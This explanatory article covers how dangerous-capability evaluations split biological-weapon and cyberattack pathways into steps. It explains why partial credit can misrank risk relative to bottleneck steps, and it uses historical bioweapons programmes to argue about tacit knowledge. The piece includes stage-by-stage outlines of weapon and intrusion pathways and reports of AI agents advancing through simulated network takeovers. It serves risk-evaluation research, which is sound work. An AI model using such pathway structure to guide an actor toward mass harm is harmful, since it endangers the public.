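# Bottleneck steps and what partial task completion says about the risk of AI misuse

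## How harmful pathways are divided into steps and scored

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run them on their own models, and some governments run them too. Causing such harm takes many separate tasks, so test designers usually divide the work into steps and count how many the system completes. The count is easy to interpret when a system completes all or none of the steps, but much harder when it completes only some.

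The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported an example of partial completion. It built a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can safely run multi-step attacks. The attack on this range has 32 steps and ends with the takeover of a company's network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. An evaluator could describe that model as halfway to an autonomous attacker, or as a system that handles the routine work and then gets stuck. The average is consistent with both descriptions because it doesn't measure what the remaining steps require.

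### The main terms

A pathway is the ordered set of steps that an actor must complete to cause a given harm. It is part of a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what pathway and with what resources. Test designers start with the threat model because it determines which steps matter. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a software developer who attacks the infrastructure site where he works. Learning the layout of the site's network could be a serious obstacle for an outsider. The developer already knows most of it, so an AI model that is good at such research adds little to this threat, and Gekker and colleagues would instead test for movement inside the network.

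A bottleneck step is one where most attempts fail or most of the time is spent. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines it from the attacker's side as a stage with significant hurdles, measured by the time, effort and knowledge the stage takes and by how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Its example of a demanding task is finding a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, which can take an expert months.

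Some steps have a substitutable route, meaning another way to complete the step if the first fails. For example, an intruder may enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. End-to-end success means completing every required step in a single attempt, by any route. Partial credit is a score for the share of steps completed, whether or not the attempt reaches the end. Attempts earn it by producing observable intermediate results, called checkpoints or, in some studies, milestones.

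Uplift is the gain in an actor's success from using AI, compared with the tools the actor already had. If a search engine would have taken the same person through a step, a model that completes the step provides no uplift there. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) therefore define a dangerous level of capability relative to existing tools. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Both ideas appear in company policy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected threshold texts in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk depends on "sufficient uplift", and one of OpenAI's applies to a model that "removes existing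 bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. For example, a laboratory technician who can tell at a glance that a culture has gone wrong may be unable to write down how they know. The concept is central to arguments about AI misuse because most AI assistance comes as text or images, which may not be enough to teach such skills.

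Many writers call a bottleneck a "rate-limiting step", a term from chemistry. A chemical reaction often runs through a series of smaller reactions, each of which uses what the previous one produced. If one is much slower than the rest, it sets the speed of the whole, and a catalyst for any of the others hardly changes how fast the final product appears. Similarly, help with an easy step in a harmful pathway adds little while the hard step stays just as hard, and once somebody removes the hard step, the next hardest becomes the limit. The analogy is otherwise loose, because chemists measure speed across vast numbers of molecules, while an attacker makes a limited number of attempts, any of which may fail. An attacker who gets stuck can also look for another route or recruit someone with the missing skill.

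### The biological pathway and the cyberattack chain

Writers on biological weapons commonly divide the pathway into about five stages, from ideation to delivery. For cyberattacks, the usual division is the seven-phase Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which Rodriguez and colleagues adapted for AI systems. The table compares the two and shows the main barrier at each stage. A barrier is informational if a document could remove it, physical if the actor needs materials, equipment or access to a place, and tacit if the actor needs practised skill.

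| Pathway | Stage | What the actor must achieve | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ideation | Settle on an aim and a plan | Informational |
| Biological | Acquisition | Obtain materials and equipment | Physical, partly informational |
| Biological | Production | Make enough of the harmful material | Tacit and physical |
| Biological | Formulation | Bring the material into a stable, usable form | Tacit and informational |
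| Biological | Delivery | Expose the intended target | Physical and tacit |
| Cyber | Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Informational |
| Cyber | Weaponization | Prepare a malicious tool | Informational and tacit |
| Cyber | Delivery | Get the tool to the target | Informational |
| Cyber | Exploitation | Use a weakness to gain entry | Informational and tacit |
| Cyber | Installation | Secure a lasting presence | Informational and tacit |
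| Cyber | Command and control | Direct the captured system from outside | Informational |
| Cyber | Actions on objectives | Steal, disrupt or destroy | Informational |

The last column is a rough guide, because a trained professional and a novice face different barriers at the same stage. "Weaponization" is an early phase in the cyber chain, but biologists tend to use the word for the late work of turning material into something that can cause mass harm.

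Almost all the physical steps are in the biological pathway. An AI agent, a model that has tools and acts on its own over many steps, can attempt every phase of a cyberattack directly, and testers can observe this on a cyber range. In biology, a person has to do the physical work for the model unless an automated laboratory does it. So a system's score on written questions covers more of the cyber pathway than of the biological one.

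Designers choose how to divide a harmful pathway into steps. AISI divided an intrusion into 32 steps, while the Lockheed Martin chain has seven phases. If a designer divides the early work into many small steps and the late work into a few large ones, a system that stops at the same point will get a higher partial score, so "half the steps" is meaningful only for a particular list.

### Why evaluators adopted partial credit

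A pass-fail score stays at zero until a system can complete the whole task. Gekker and colleagues describe a system that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly but goes wrong at the last step, and so gets the same zero as a system that understood none of it. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that one mistake can ruin a whole attempt at a long task, so a slight fall in an agent's error rate can raise its overall success dramatically. A developer who watches only the pass rate would keep seeing zeros until the model was already dangerous.

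Developers want advance warning because safeguards take time to prepare and because nobody tests a model continuously during training. The usual approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, is to set the alarm below the dangerous level, with a buffer measured in computing effort or in months. This requires a score that changes before the model reaches the dangerous level. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) also present such testing as a source of early warning.

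Splitting a task into steps also makes low success rates easier to estimate. If a system completes a task once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs about a thousand runs to see one success, and each run may last hours. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method to address this problem. They split a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, then ran the agent several times from the start of each one, using a human-written solution in place of the earlier work. The share of these attempts that pass a milestone is its conditional success rate, and multiplying the rates for all the milestones gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task. For tasks that the agent could not complete even in pieces, they had an expert choose among the model's proposed actions and measured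 how much help the expert had to give.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a task with four milestones on which two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a complete attempt succeeds. If each model had instead failed the whole task forty times, the same statistics would have given a much weaker bound of about 9 percent. The difference comes entirely from multiplying the milestone probabilities together, which assumes that the agent has to pass every milestone and that the prepared starting points resemble the ones it would reach by itself.

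The bound also applies to only one attempt, and a real actor can keep trying. From the same forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries at single milestones an agent could make while its total chance of completion stayed below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. The scores are identical in both cases, so an evaluator can only tell which one applies by understanding the task.

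Højmark and colleagues checked the method against known success rates on ten harmless multi-step tasks, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were within the margin of error for nine of the ten tasks. An evaluator of real harm would have to count any run that ended in the right answer. Counted that way, the estimates were too low, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test, and seven of the ten fell outside the margin of error. The agents had found solutions that the milestones did not describe.

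Shah and colleagues (2025) write that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement and not only pass or fail, and they cite the milestones of Phuong and colleagues as the way to do this. Several later tests have kept the milestones but no longer estimate a probability. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which introduces a set of hacking exercises for AI agents, adds up the checkpoints that an agent passes, because agents often make measurable progress without completing the exercise. AISI's average of 16 steps is the same kind of count. A count takes less work to produce than a set of conditional success rates and is simple to audit, but it does not estimate how likely the final outcome is. Completing 50 percent of the steps does not imply anything like a 50 percent chance of reaching that outcome.

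Partial credit is also the natural measure for some threat models. A model acting alone causes the harm only if it completes the whole task, but a single completed step might be enough to help a person who can do most of the work and is stuck at one point. Gekker and colleagues recommend averaging over sub-tasks for such cases. Shah and colleagues note that in biology nobody can run the full test, in which an amateur tries to build a weapon with AI help, so a multiple-choice test on part of the process has to stand in for it.

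### The question about a rising score

All of these uses depend on whether a rise in partial credit means that the final outcome has become more likely. Partial credit can rise without any change in that likelihood. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, uses end-to-end success to measure overall reliability and checkpoints to show where an agent fails. One model in that study seemed poor at reusing an earlier result, but the checkpoints showed that it usually hadn't got far enough to have a result to reuse.

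Evidence from ordinary agent tasks suggests that completing intermediate steps can be a weak predictor of completing the whole task. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) scored 4,455 recorded runs against checklists and tested whether runs with no failed item also officially succeeded. The two results agreed in 97.6 percent of runs when the checklist included the final outcome, and in 66.4 percent when it did not. The study warns that a high score can hide one fatal violation among many satisfied items.

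AISI's range shows that an average score can rise without giving advance warning of a completed attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 for each of the other seven, only slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average. Most of the increase therefore came from the completed attacks. Partial credit works as a warning only if the score rises while end-to-end success is still at zero, and only if the rise comes from steps that bring completion closer.

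## What success on each step implies for the whole pathway

How much improving one step raises end-to-end success depends on the success rates of all the other steps. In a hypothetical pathway, six steps have conditional success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.5. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 pass the first step, 720 the second, 576 the third and 403 the fourth. Only 20 pass the fifth and 10 the sixth, so end-to-end success is 1.0 percent.

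Written as a formula, with p₁ for the conditional success rate of the first step and so on, the chance of end-to-end success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Anterola and colleagues build their risk models on this formula and note that it is an exact rule of probability. It holds even when the steps affect one another, because each rate counts only the attempts that reached that step. Errors come from the numbers people put into it, for example when they measure each step separately, or from applying it to an actor who has several routes or several tries. To estimate harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply P by the number of attempts in a year and by the harm from one success, so doubling P doubles the expected harm if the other two stay the same.

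### Room for improvement

Because the formula multiplies the rates, the same proportional gain has the same effect on any step. End-to-end success rises by a tenth whether the first rate goes from 0.9 to 0.99 or the fifth goes from 0.05 to 0.055. But the fifth rate has much more room to rise. No rate can exceed 1, so improving a step with success rate p can multiply end-to-end success by at most 1/p.

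| Step | Success rate | Attempts left, out of 1,000 | Largest possible gain (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 900 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 0.8 | 720 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 0.8 | 576 | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 0.7 | 403 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 times |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 times |

Making all of the first four steps certain would multiply the overall chance of success by only about 2.5. The fifth step is the bottleneck because making it certain would multiply that chance by 20.

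Two hypothetical AI models could help an actor along this pathway. Model A raises the success rate of each of the first four steps to 0.99. Model B raises only the fifth step's rate, from 0.05 to 0.25, so three in four attempts at that step still fail. End-to-end success rises from 1.0 percent to 2.4 percent with model A and to 5.0 percent with model B.

### How partial credit ranks the two models

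Without help, attempts complete 44 percent of the steps on average. Model A raises this to 66 percent and model B to 46 percent. Success is twice as likely with model B as with model A, but an evaluator who went by partial credit would call model A much more dangerous.

The ranking is wrong because an attempt that fails at the fifth step still gets four-sixths of the credit. Improving the early steps lets many more attempts reach that point, while improving the fifth step adds credit only for the last two steps, and only in the 40 percent of attempts that get that far. A model that made the fifth step certain to succeed would raise end-to-end success to 20 percent, but the average would rise only to 53 percent, well below model A's. Testing every step from a prepared starting point and averaging the six success rates doesn't correct the ranking, since the average is 62.5 percent without help,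 75 percent with model A and 66 percent with model B.

Partial credit also depends on where the hard step comes. If the step with a success rate of 0.05 came first and the others followed in the same order, end-to-end success would still be 1.0 percent, but attempts would complete only 3 percent of the steps on average.

The bottleneck's success rate is also the hardest to measure. An evaluator who tries the fifth step ten times will see no successes in about 60 percent of such tests, and so can't easily distinguish a rate of 0.05 from a rate of 0.01. The end-to-end estimate is the product of the step rates, so it carries the same uncertainty. Using borrowed rates for one cyberattack pathway, Anterola and colleagues varied the rate of one late phase between 0.50 and 0.80 and another between 0.70 and 0.95, and end-to-end success moved from about 0.05 to about 0.12. For this reason, estimators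 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) are asked for a minimum and a maximum as well as a best guess.

Some steps matter because the quality of their output affects later steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that early phases such as reconnaissance arguably cannot fail in some attacks, so their success rate is 100 percent with or without AI. Better reconnaissance can still make a later phase more likely to work. Suppose that more careful early work in the six-step example raised the fifth rate from 0.05 to 0.10. End-to-end success would double, while the early rates and the average share of steps completed would hardly change. A checklist that records only pass or fail would not show that the early work had improved.

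### Substitutable routes

So far the actor has had one route through each step. Suppose instead that the actor can try two routes through the fifth step, with success rates of 0.05 and 0.10. Both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so at least one works with probability 0.145. End-to-end success rises from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, even though neither route has improved.

Anterola and colleagues use this calculation for initial entry to a computer network, and they recommend it for acquisition and delivery in the biological pathway. A model that allows only one route through those stages will underestimate the risk, because the combined success rate is always at least as high as that of the best single route.

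The figure of 0.145 is correct only if the routes fail independently. If the 0.05 route works only for actors who would also have succeeded by the other route, the combined rate is 0.10. If no actor would succeed by both routes, it is 0.15. The gain from having a second route is also smaller when trying one uses up money or materials that the other needs.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents repair security weaknesses in software, gives some indication of how often alternatives fail on the same tasks. Three leading agents each repaired between 193 and 198 of the 250 weaknesses in at least one of four attempts, and together they repaired 226. Using different agents therefore helped, but all three failed on 24 weaknesses, compared with about 3 if their failures had been independent.

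### Retries

If each try at the fifth step has an independent 0.05 chance of success, 20 tries all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.64. Allowing 20 tries instead of one therefore raises end-to-end success in the example from 1.0 to 12.9 percent, even though the actor is no more skilled.

Suppose instead that one actor in twenty knows how to do the step and always succeeds, while the other nineteen make the same mistake every time. A test that allows one try would again record a success rate of 0.05. Allowing 20 tries would not raise the rate, because the nineteen would repeat their mistake on each one.

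Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training language models to give more varied answers, treats k tries whose results have a correlation of ρ as about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent tries, an adjustment it describes as crude. At a correlation of 0.2, 20 tries count as about four, and the chance of passing the fifth step falls from 0.64 to 0.19.

Results from ordinary software tasks suggest that AI agents often fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. On average, an agent completed 51 percent of the chains in a single attempt. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, eight attempts at a chain would almost always include a success, but the agents completed an average of only 71 percent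 of chains at least once in eight attempts. All ten agents tended to fail on the same chains.

*CWE-bench* shows that retries can change which agent looks most capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired 138 weaknesses in all four attempts and had mixed results on only 44, so repeated attempts added little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on a single attempt was 6.6 percentage points lower, but it had mixed results on 92 weaknesses, and over four attempts it repaired slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator worried about a persistent attacker therefore needs to know how an agent's failures are spread across tasks as well as how many there are.

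How many tries an actor needs depends, as with the Gemini milestones, on whether progress survives a failure. If it does, a step with rate p takes 1/p tries on average, and the averages for the six steps add up to 27 tries. The fifth step accounts for 20 of these. If every failure sends the actor back to the beginning, the average is 359. One run through the example lasts 3.6 tries on average before it fails or finishes, and only about one run in a hundred finishes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the general formulas, which produce these figures for the two AI models:

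| Help from AI | End-to-end success in one attempt | Average share of steps completed | Average tries if progress survives a failure | Average tries if every failure means starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 44% | 27 | 359 |
| Model A: first four steps at 0.99 | 2.4% | 66% | 26 | 206 |
| Model B: fifth step at 0.25 | 5.0% | 46% | 11 | 73 |

Model A saves only one try for an actor who keeps earlier progress, because the early steps were not the bottleneck. It is much more useful to an actor who has to start again after every failure and so repeats the early steps many times. Model B is still more useful in both cases.

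How much repeated attempts raise the risk also depends on whether progress survives a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, as long as completion remains unlikely, doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the chance of success if every failure erases all progress. If progress survives, doubling the tries on a pathway of four equally hard steps multiplies the chance by about 16.

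Tries cost money and time, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that a fixed budget allows fewer tries per step on a longer pathway. An actor who can tell where the attempt is stuck can use the budget better. In the example, 24 tries divided equally among the six steps give a 17 percent chance of completion. If the actor instead repeats each step until it succeeds and then moves to the next, the chance rises to 58 percent with the same 24 tries, because most of them go to the bottleneck.

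### Shared ability

Actors who are good at one step of a pathway are often good at the others. Suppose that half of all actors have a 90 percent chance of passing each step and the other half have a 10 percent chance. An evaluator who tested five steps separately, each with a new group of actors, would find an average pass rate of 50 percent on each step. Multiplying the five rates together would give an estimate that 3.1 percent of actors complete the pathway. But the more able half would complete all five steps 59 percent of the time and the other half almost never, so 29.5 percent of all actors would complete it.

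Multiplying the success rates still gives the right answer if each rate is conditional on passing the earlier steps. If half of 100 actors pass each step 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, 50 actors pass the first step, 45 from the able half and 5 from the other. Of those 50, 41 pass the second step. Knowing that an actor passed the first step therefore raises the estimated chance of passing the second from 50 to 82 percent. For actors who pass both, the chance of passing the third is 89 percent. Multiplying the conditional rates for all five steps gives a 29.5 percent chance of completing the pathway.

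In a case like this, results on early steps help predict results on the hard ones, because an actor who has passed one step is probably in the able half. How much a step helps depends on how well it separates able actors from the others, and easy steps tend to do this poorly. If able actors passed the first step at a rate of 0.95 and the others at 0.85, passing it would raise the chance of passing the next step only from 0.50 to 0.52. Failing it would be more informative, lowering the chance to 0.30.

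Success on the easy step can also stop being informative when an AI model does that step for everyone. In the case where the two halves pass every step at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that takes all actors through the first step doubles that step's rate from 0.5 to 1. End-to-end success rises only from 29.5 to 32.8 percent, whereas the product formula with the old conditional rates predicts that it doubles to 59 percent. Most of the additional actors who pass the first step are from the less able half, and they fail later. Passing the first step is no longer evidence of ability, so the rate at the second step falls from 0.82 to 0.50. A correlation between steps among unaided actors therefore doesn't show that help with one step will bring success on another.

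Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every attempt. If the factor is favourable with probability r, two steps both succeed with probability r, whereas multiplying their separate success rates would give r². At r = 0.05, the actual probability is 5 percent, but multiplying gives 0.25 percent. Tight milestone bounds require ruling out this kind of dependence.

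For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues propose separate success rates for each tier of actor, from novices to state programmes, so that the rates already reflect the laboratory skill that helps a team through several stages. But their cyber model leaves out the correlation between stages, so its results could be too low if the same skills help an attacker at several of them.

Under a strict definition of success, multiplying the success rates for separate steps predicted fairly well how often AI agents would complete a chain of coding tasks. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time, which would imply completing 36 percent of 20-request chains if the requests were independent. They completed 39 percent of chains without missing a request or breaking a test. When only the final state of the code counted, they succeeded on 51 percent,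 because they had repaired some earlier mistakes. But they failed about twice as often on requests that followed an unnoticed mistake as on requests that started from sound code. So a rate measured from a prepared, correct starting point can be too optimistic about an agent that has to build on its own work.

Shared ability can also make success rates rise from step to step, because the less able actors drop out along the way. An evaluator who saw only the pooled rates of 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89 in the example might wrongly conclude that the later steps were easier or that the actors were learning.

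The same ambiguity appears in a debate about how AI agents fail on long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to 50 percent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained METR's data by modelling a task as many small steps, each equally likely to end the attempt. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Such a task has no bottleneck, because the chance of failing in the next hour is the same however far the agent has got.

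In February 2026, Ord withdrew that account in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton appeared to show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce the same curve. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

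Zhao's remedy is to run the same agent on the same task repeatedly, which can reveal a mixture of success rates that the average conceals. In the two-group example, two tries at one step by the same actor both succeed 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if every actor had a rate of 0.5. METR's data contain such a pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls the usual assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong".

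Zhao found no model whose risk of failure clearly fell during a task, after using the repeated runs to allow for the mixture of easier and harder tasks. For five of the strongest models in the older of two data sets, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk, although this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. So an agent that has completed much of a pathway hasn't necessarily become more likely to finish it, and may just have been given an easier pathway.

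### Time

Some steps limit a pathway because they take a long time, even if every attempt eventually passes them. The times of the steps add, whereas their success rates multiply, but the conclusion is similar. Suppose a pathway takes ten months and one step takes eight of them. A model that made all the other steps instant would save two months, while one that halved the long step would save four. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a job takes a share f of the time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/f times as fast, which is 1.25 times here.

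The rule applies to steps done one after another. When an actor can work on several steps at once, the total time depends on the sequence of consecutive steps that takes longest, and help with a step outside that sequence saves no time.

The slowest step may not be the one where most attempts fail, so help with a slow but easy step can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose that the early work takes nine weeks, that each try at the hard step takes one week and succeeds with probability 0.05, and that each failure forces the actor to redo the early work. In 50 weeks the actor gets five tries, with a 23 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If AI made the early work instant, the actor would get 50 tries, and the chance would rise to 92 percent if the failures are independent. If the actor makes the same mistake every time, the extra 45 tries don't help.

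## The case that credit for easy steps says little about risk

In the six-step example, help with the four easy steps barely raised the chance of success, because nearly every attempt still failed at the fifth. Some researchers think real pathways to mass harm are similar. In their view, groups that tried to build weapons capable of mass harm usually failed at work that takes practised skill, and seldom because they lacked a plan, a published method or a piece of equipment. They therefore think an AI system that supplies plans and methods mostly gives people what they could already get.

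By the same reasoning, progress on the skilled work matters far more than its share of the score would suggest. In the example, success became five times as likely with model B, while partial credit barely changed.

### Skill that documents leave out

This argument predates large language models. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the historical record of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers. They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy. A written design contains only explicit knowledge, and new designers have to learn the rest from experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and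 no new generation learned it, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. A later programme would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at first underestimated how hard the bomb would be to design. They thought the hard part was producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. A checklist drawn up by those physicists would have given little credit for bomb design.

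A state needs more than skill to build a nuclear weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists nuclear material, processing plants, money and a test site among the other requirements. Most states lack several of these, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons can't show how much a shortage of skill held states back.

Materials are a smaller obstacle in biology, which makes it a better test of the argument. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article later expanded into a 2014 book, compares the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that many people each hold part of the necessary skill, so how a programme organises work and manages staff determines how much of that skill it can use. Secrecy makes that skill harder to use because it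 keeps people from sharing what they know. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, notes that the book disputes the standard assumption that a programme's early, formative stage is the crucial one.

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four more reviews of the book, along with her reply. One of her examples is a much-debated virology experiment that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article. Laboratories usually adapt a written method to their own conditions and rarely record the changes, so a reader of the article gets little of what the team learned in fourteen years. Organisations can also lose skills. After specialists retired at the end of the Cold War, the US government struggled to reproduce a material for its Trident missile warheads.

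Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science and technology, wrote *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She concludes that a militarily useful weapon requires not only money, recipes and equipment but also the accumulated experience of the people who did the work. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger*, Vogel (2013) examined the American analysts who assess such threats. According to Patel's write-up of a talk about the book, she argued that they concentrate on written knowledge and neglect tacit knowledge. Critics of AI tests now make much the same complaint.

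Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, draw on this work to argue that every stage of weapons development needs different specialists, working in differently organised teams. People learn to fix failing experiments through trial and error or apprenticeship. If they are right, a team that has mastered small-scale production may know little about large-scale production. Success at one stage would be weak evidence about the next, unlike in the two-group example, where actors who passed one step were usually good at all of them.

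### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo is the most cited case because the cult had much of what a weapons programme seems to need. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the website Second Thoughts, Olvera puts the cult's wealth at about $1 billion and lists doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its specialists. The cult sprayed what it believed was a lethal agent from a rooftop in Tokyo but harmed nobody. It had failed at every stage after planning. The material it acquired was harmless, its production and formulation were inadequate, and its delivery equipment broke down.

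Olvera notes that each step may have looked correct on paper because the cult's experts had no experience with these particular tasks and didn't know how to check the results. Aum went through every stage of the pathway, so it would have earned nearly full marks on a checklist that gave credit for carrying out each stage, but very little if the acquired material had to pass a test before any further credit was given.

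The Soviet Union got much further, producing material by the ton and making weapons from several known agents. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, it vastly expanded its programme in secret. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in her reply to the reviewers, the programme produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent in its last two decades. It could already produce familiar material, but it failed to turn new material into a weapon.

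Her explanation is that political interference, secrecy and the division of work among isolated teams kept scientists from building on one another's results. Some directors got around these problems, but what their facilities learned did not spread to the others. Some staff faked results. Extra money paid for buildings, equipment and staff but did not remove the bottleneck.

### How far the cases support the inference

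The table summarises the five programmes, using the accounts in Eden and colleagues and Olvera's figure for Aum's wealth.

| Programme | Resources | How far it got | Main obstacles, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly three decades of state funding | Built and tested several types of weapon, which the military found unsatisfactory | Poor coordination, low priority |
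| Soviet Union | More money, staff and facilities than the United States | Weapons from known agents, none from engineered ones | Fragmentation, secrecy, political interference |
| Iraq | State funding | No working weapon | Lack of expertise, violence, secrecy |
| South Africa | State funding and freedom from political control | Failed before weaponization | A director who used the resources for personal gain |
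| Aum Shinrikyo | About $1 billion and a team of specialists | Failed before weaponization | Lack of expertise, secrecy, loss of skill after a move |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework contains eight factors, three inside a programme and five outside it, so she has more possible causes than cases, and opposite explanations can fit the same facts. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, suggests that the size and fragmentation of the Soviet programme helped it, because scientists could keep out of Moscow's reach. She replies that they had little autonomy, and that South Africa's scientists had plenty of it and still failed.

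The right-hand column lists more bad management than difficult laboratory work. A programme that fails because its director misuses the money is weak evidence of how hard the science was, and a small, well-run group might do better. Aum offers a partial check, because the cult did make a chemical weapon under the same leaders, with the same wealth and need for secrecy, and used it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A study of the cult quoted by Marris and colleagues suggests that biological weapons require more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones, which chemists may be able to make from documents. The comparison covers only one group, and its two projects may have differed in other ways, but it is the best evidence in these cases that something besides bad management stopped the biological work.

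The result also depends on what counts as a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only something that can cause mass casualties when an attacker delivers it. Hymans objects that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. She replies that this was an accident with an unfinished product. But a group that only wanted to kill people might not need a finished one. Her definition also leaves out a crude attack by an American religious group in 1984, and the assassination weapons that Hymans says were the South African programme's main task.

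Some attackers already have laboratory skills. Marris and colleagues point out that the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, one of the few real cases of bioterrorism, have been attributed to a professional biologist who worked for the Department of Defense. The laboratory work that stops a novice would not have been a bottleneck for him.

A more serious problem for the claim that easy steps never stopped anyone is that all five programmes employed trained scientists. People who gave up while planning would have left little trace, and nobody can count the people who never had the idea. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, said that the group considered biological weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. So the first stage of the pathway had been a real barrier for al-Qaeda until its enemies removed it. If AI led ten times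 as many people to make an attempt, expected harm would rise tenfold even if each attempt were as likely to fail as before.

Secrecy limits the evidence on both sides. Investigators rely on interviews and on records that some participants falsified, and a successful programme that nobody detected would be missing from the sample. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says American intelligence has a weak record of estimating biological threats.

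Vogel writes that looking at individual stages "can only produce a distorted picture of an actor's progress", because the organisms have to stay alive and keep their properties until delivery. This applies to credit for hard stages as well as easy ones. In an earlier article, *Bioweapons proliferation*, she also calls existing accounts of tacit knowledge insufficient for assessing the threat.

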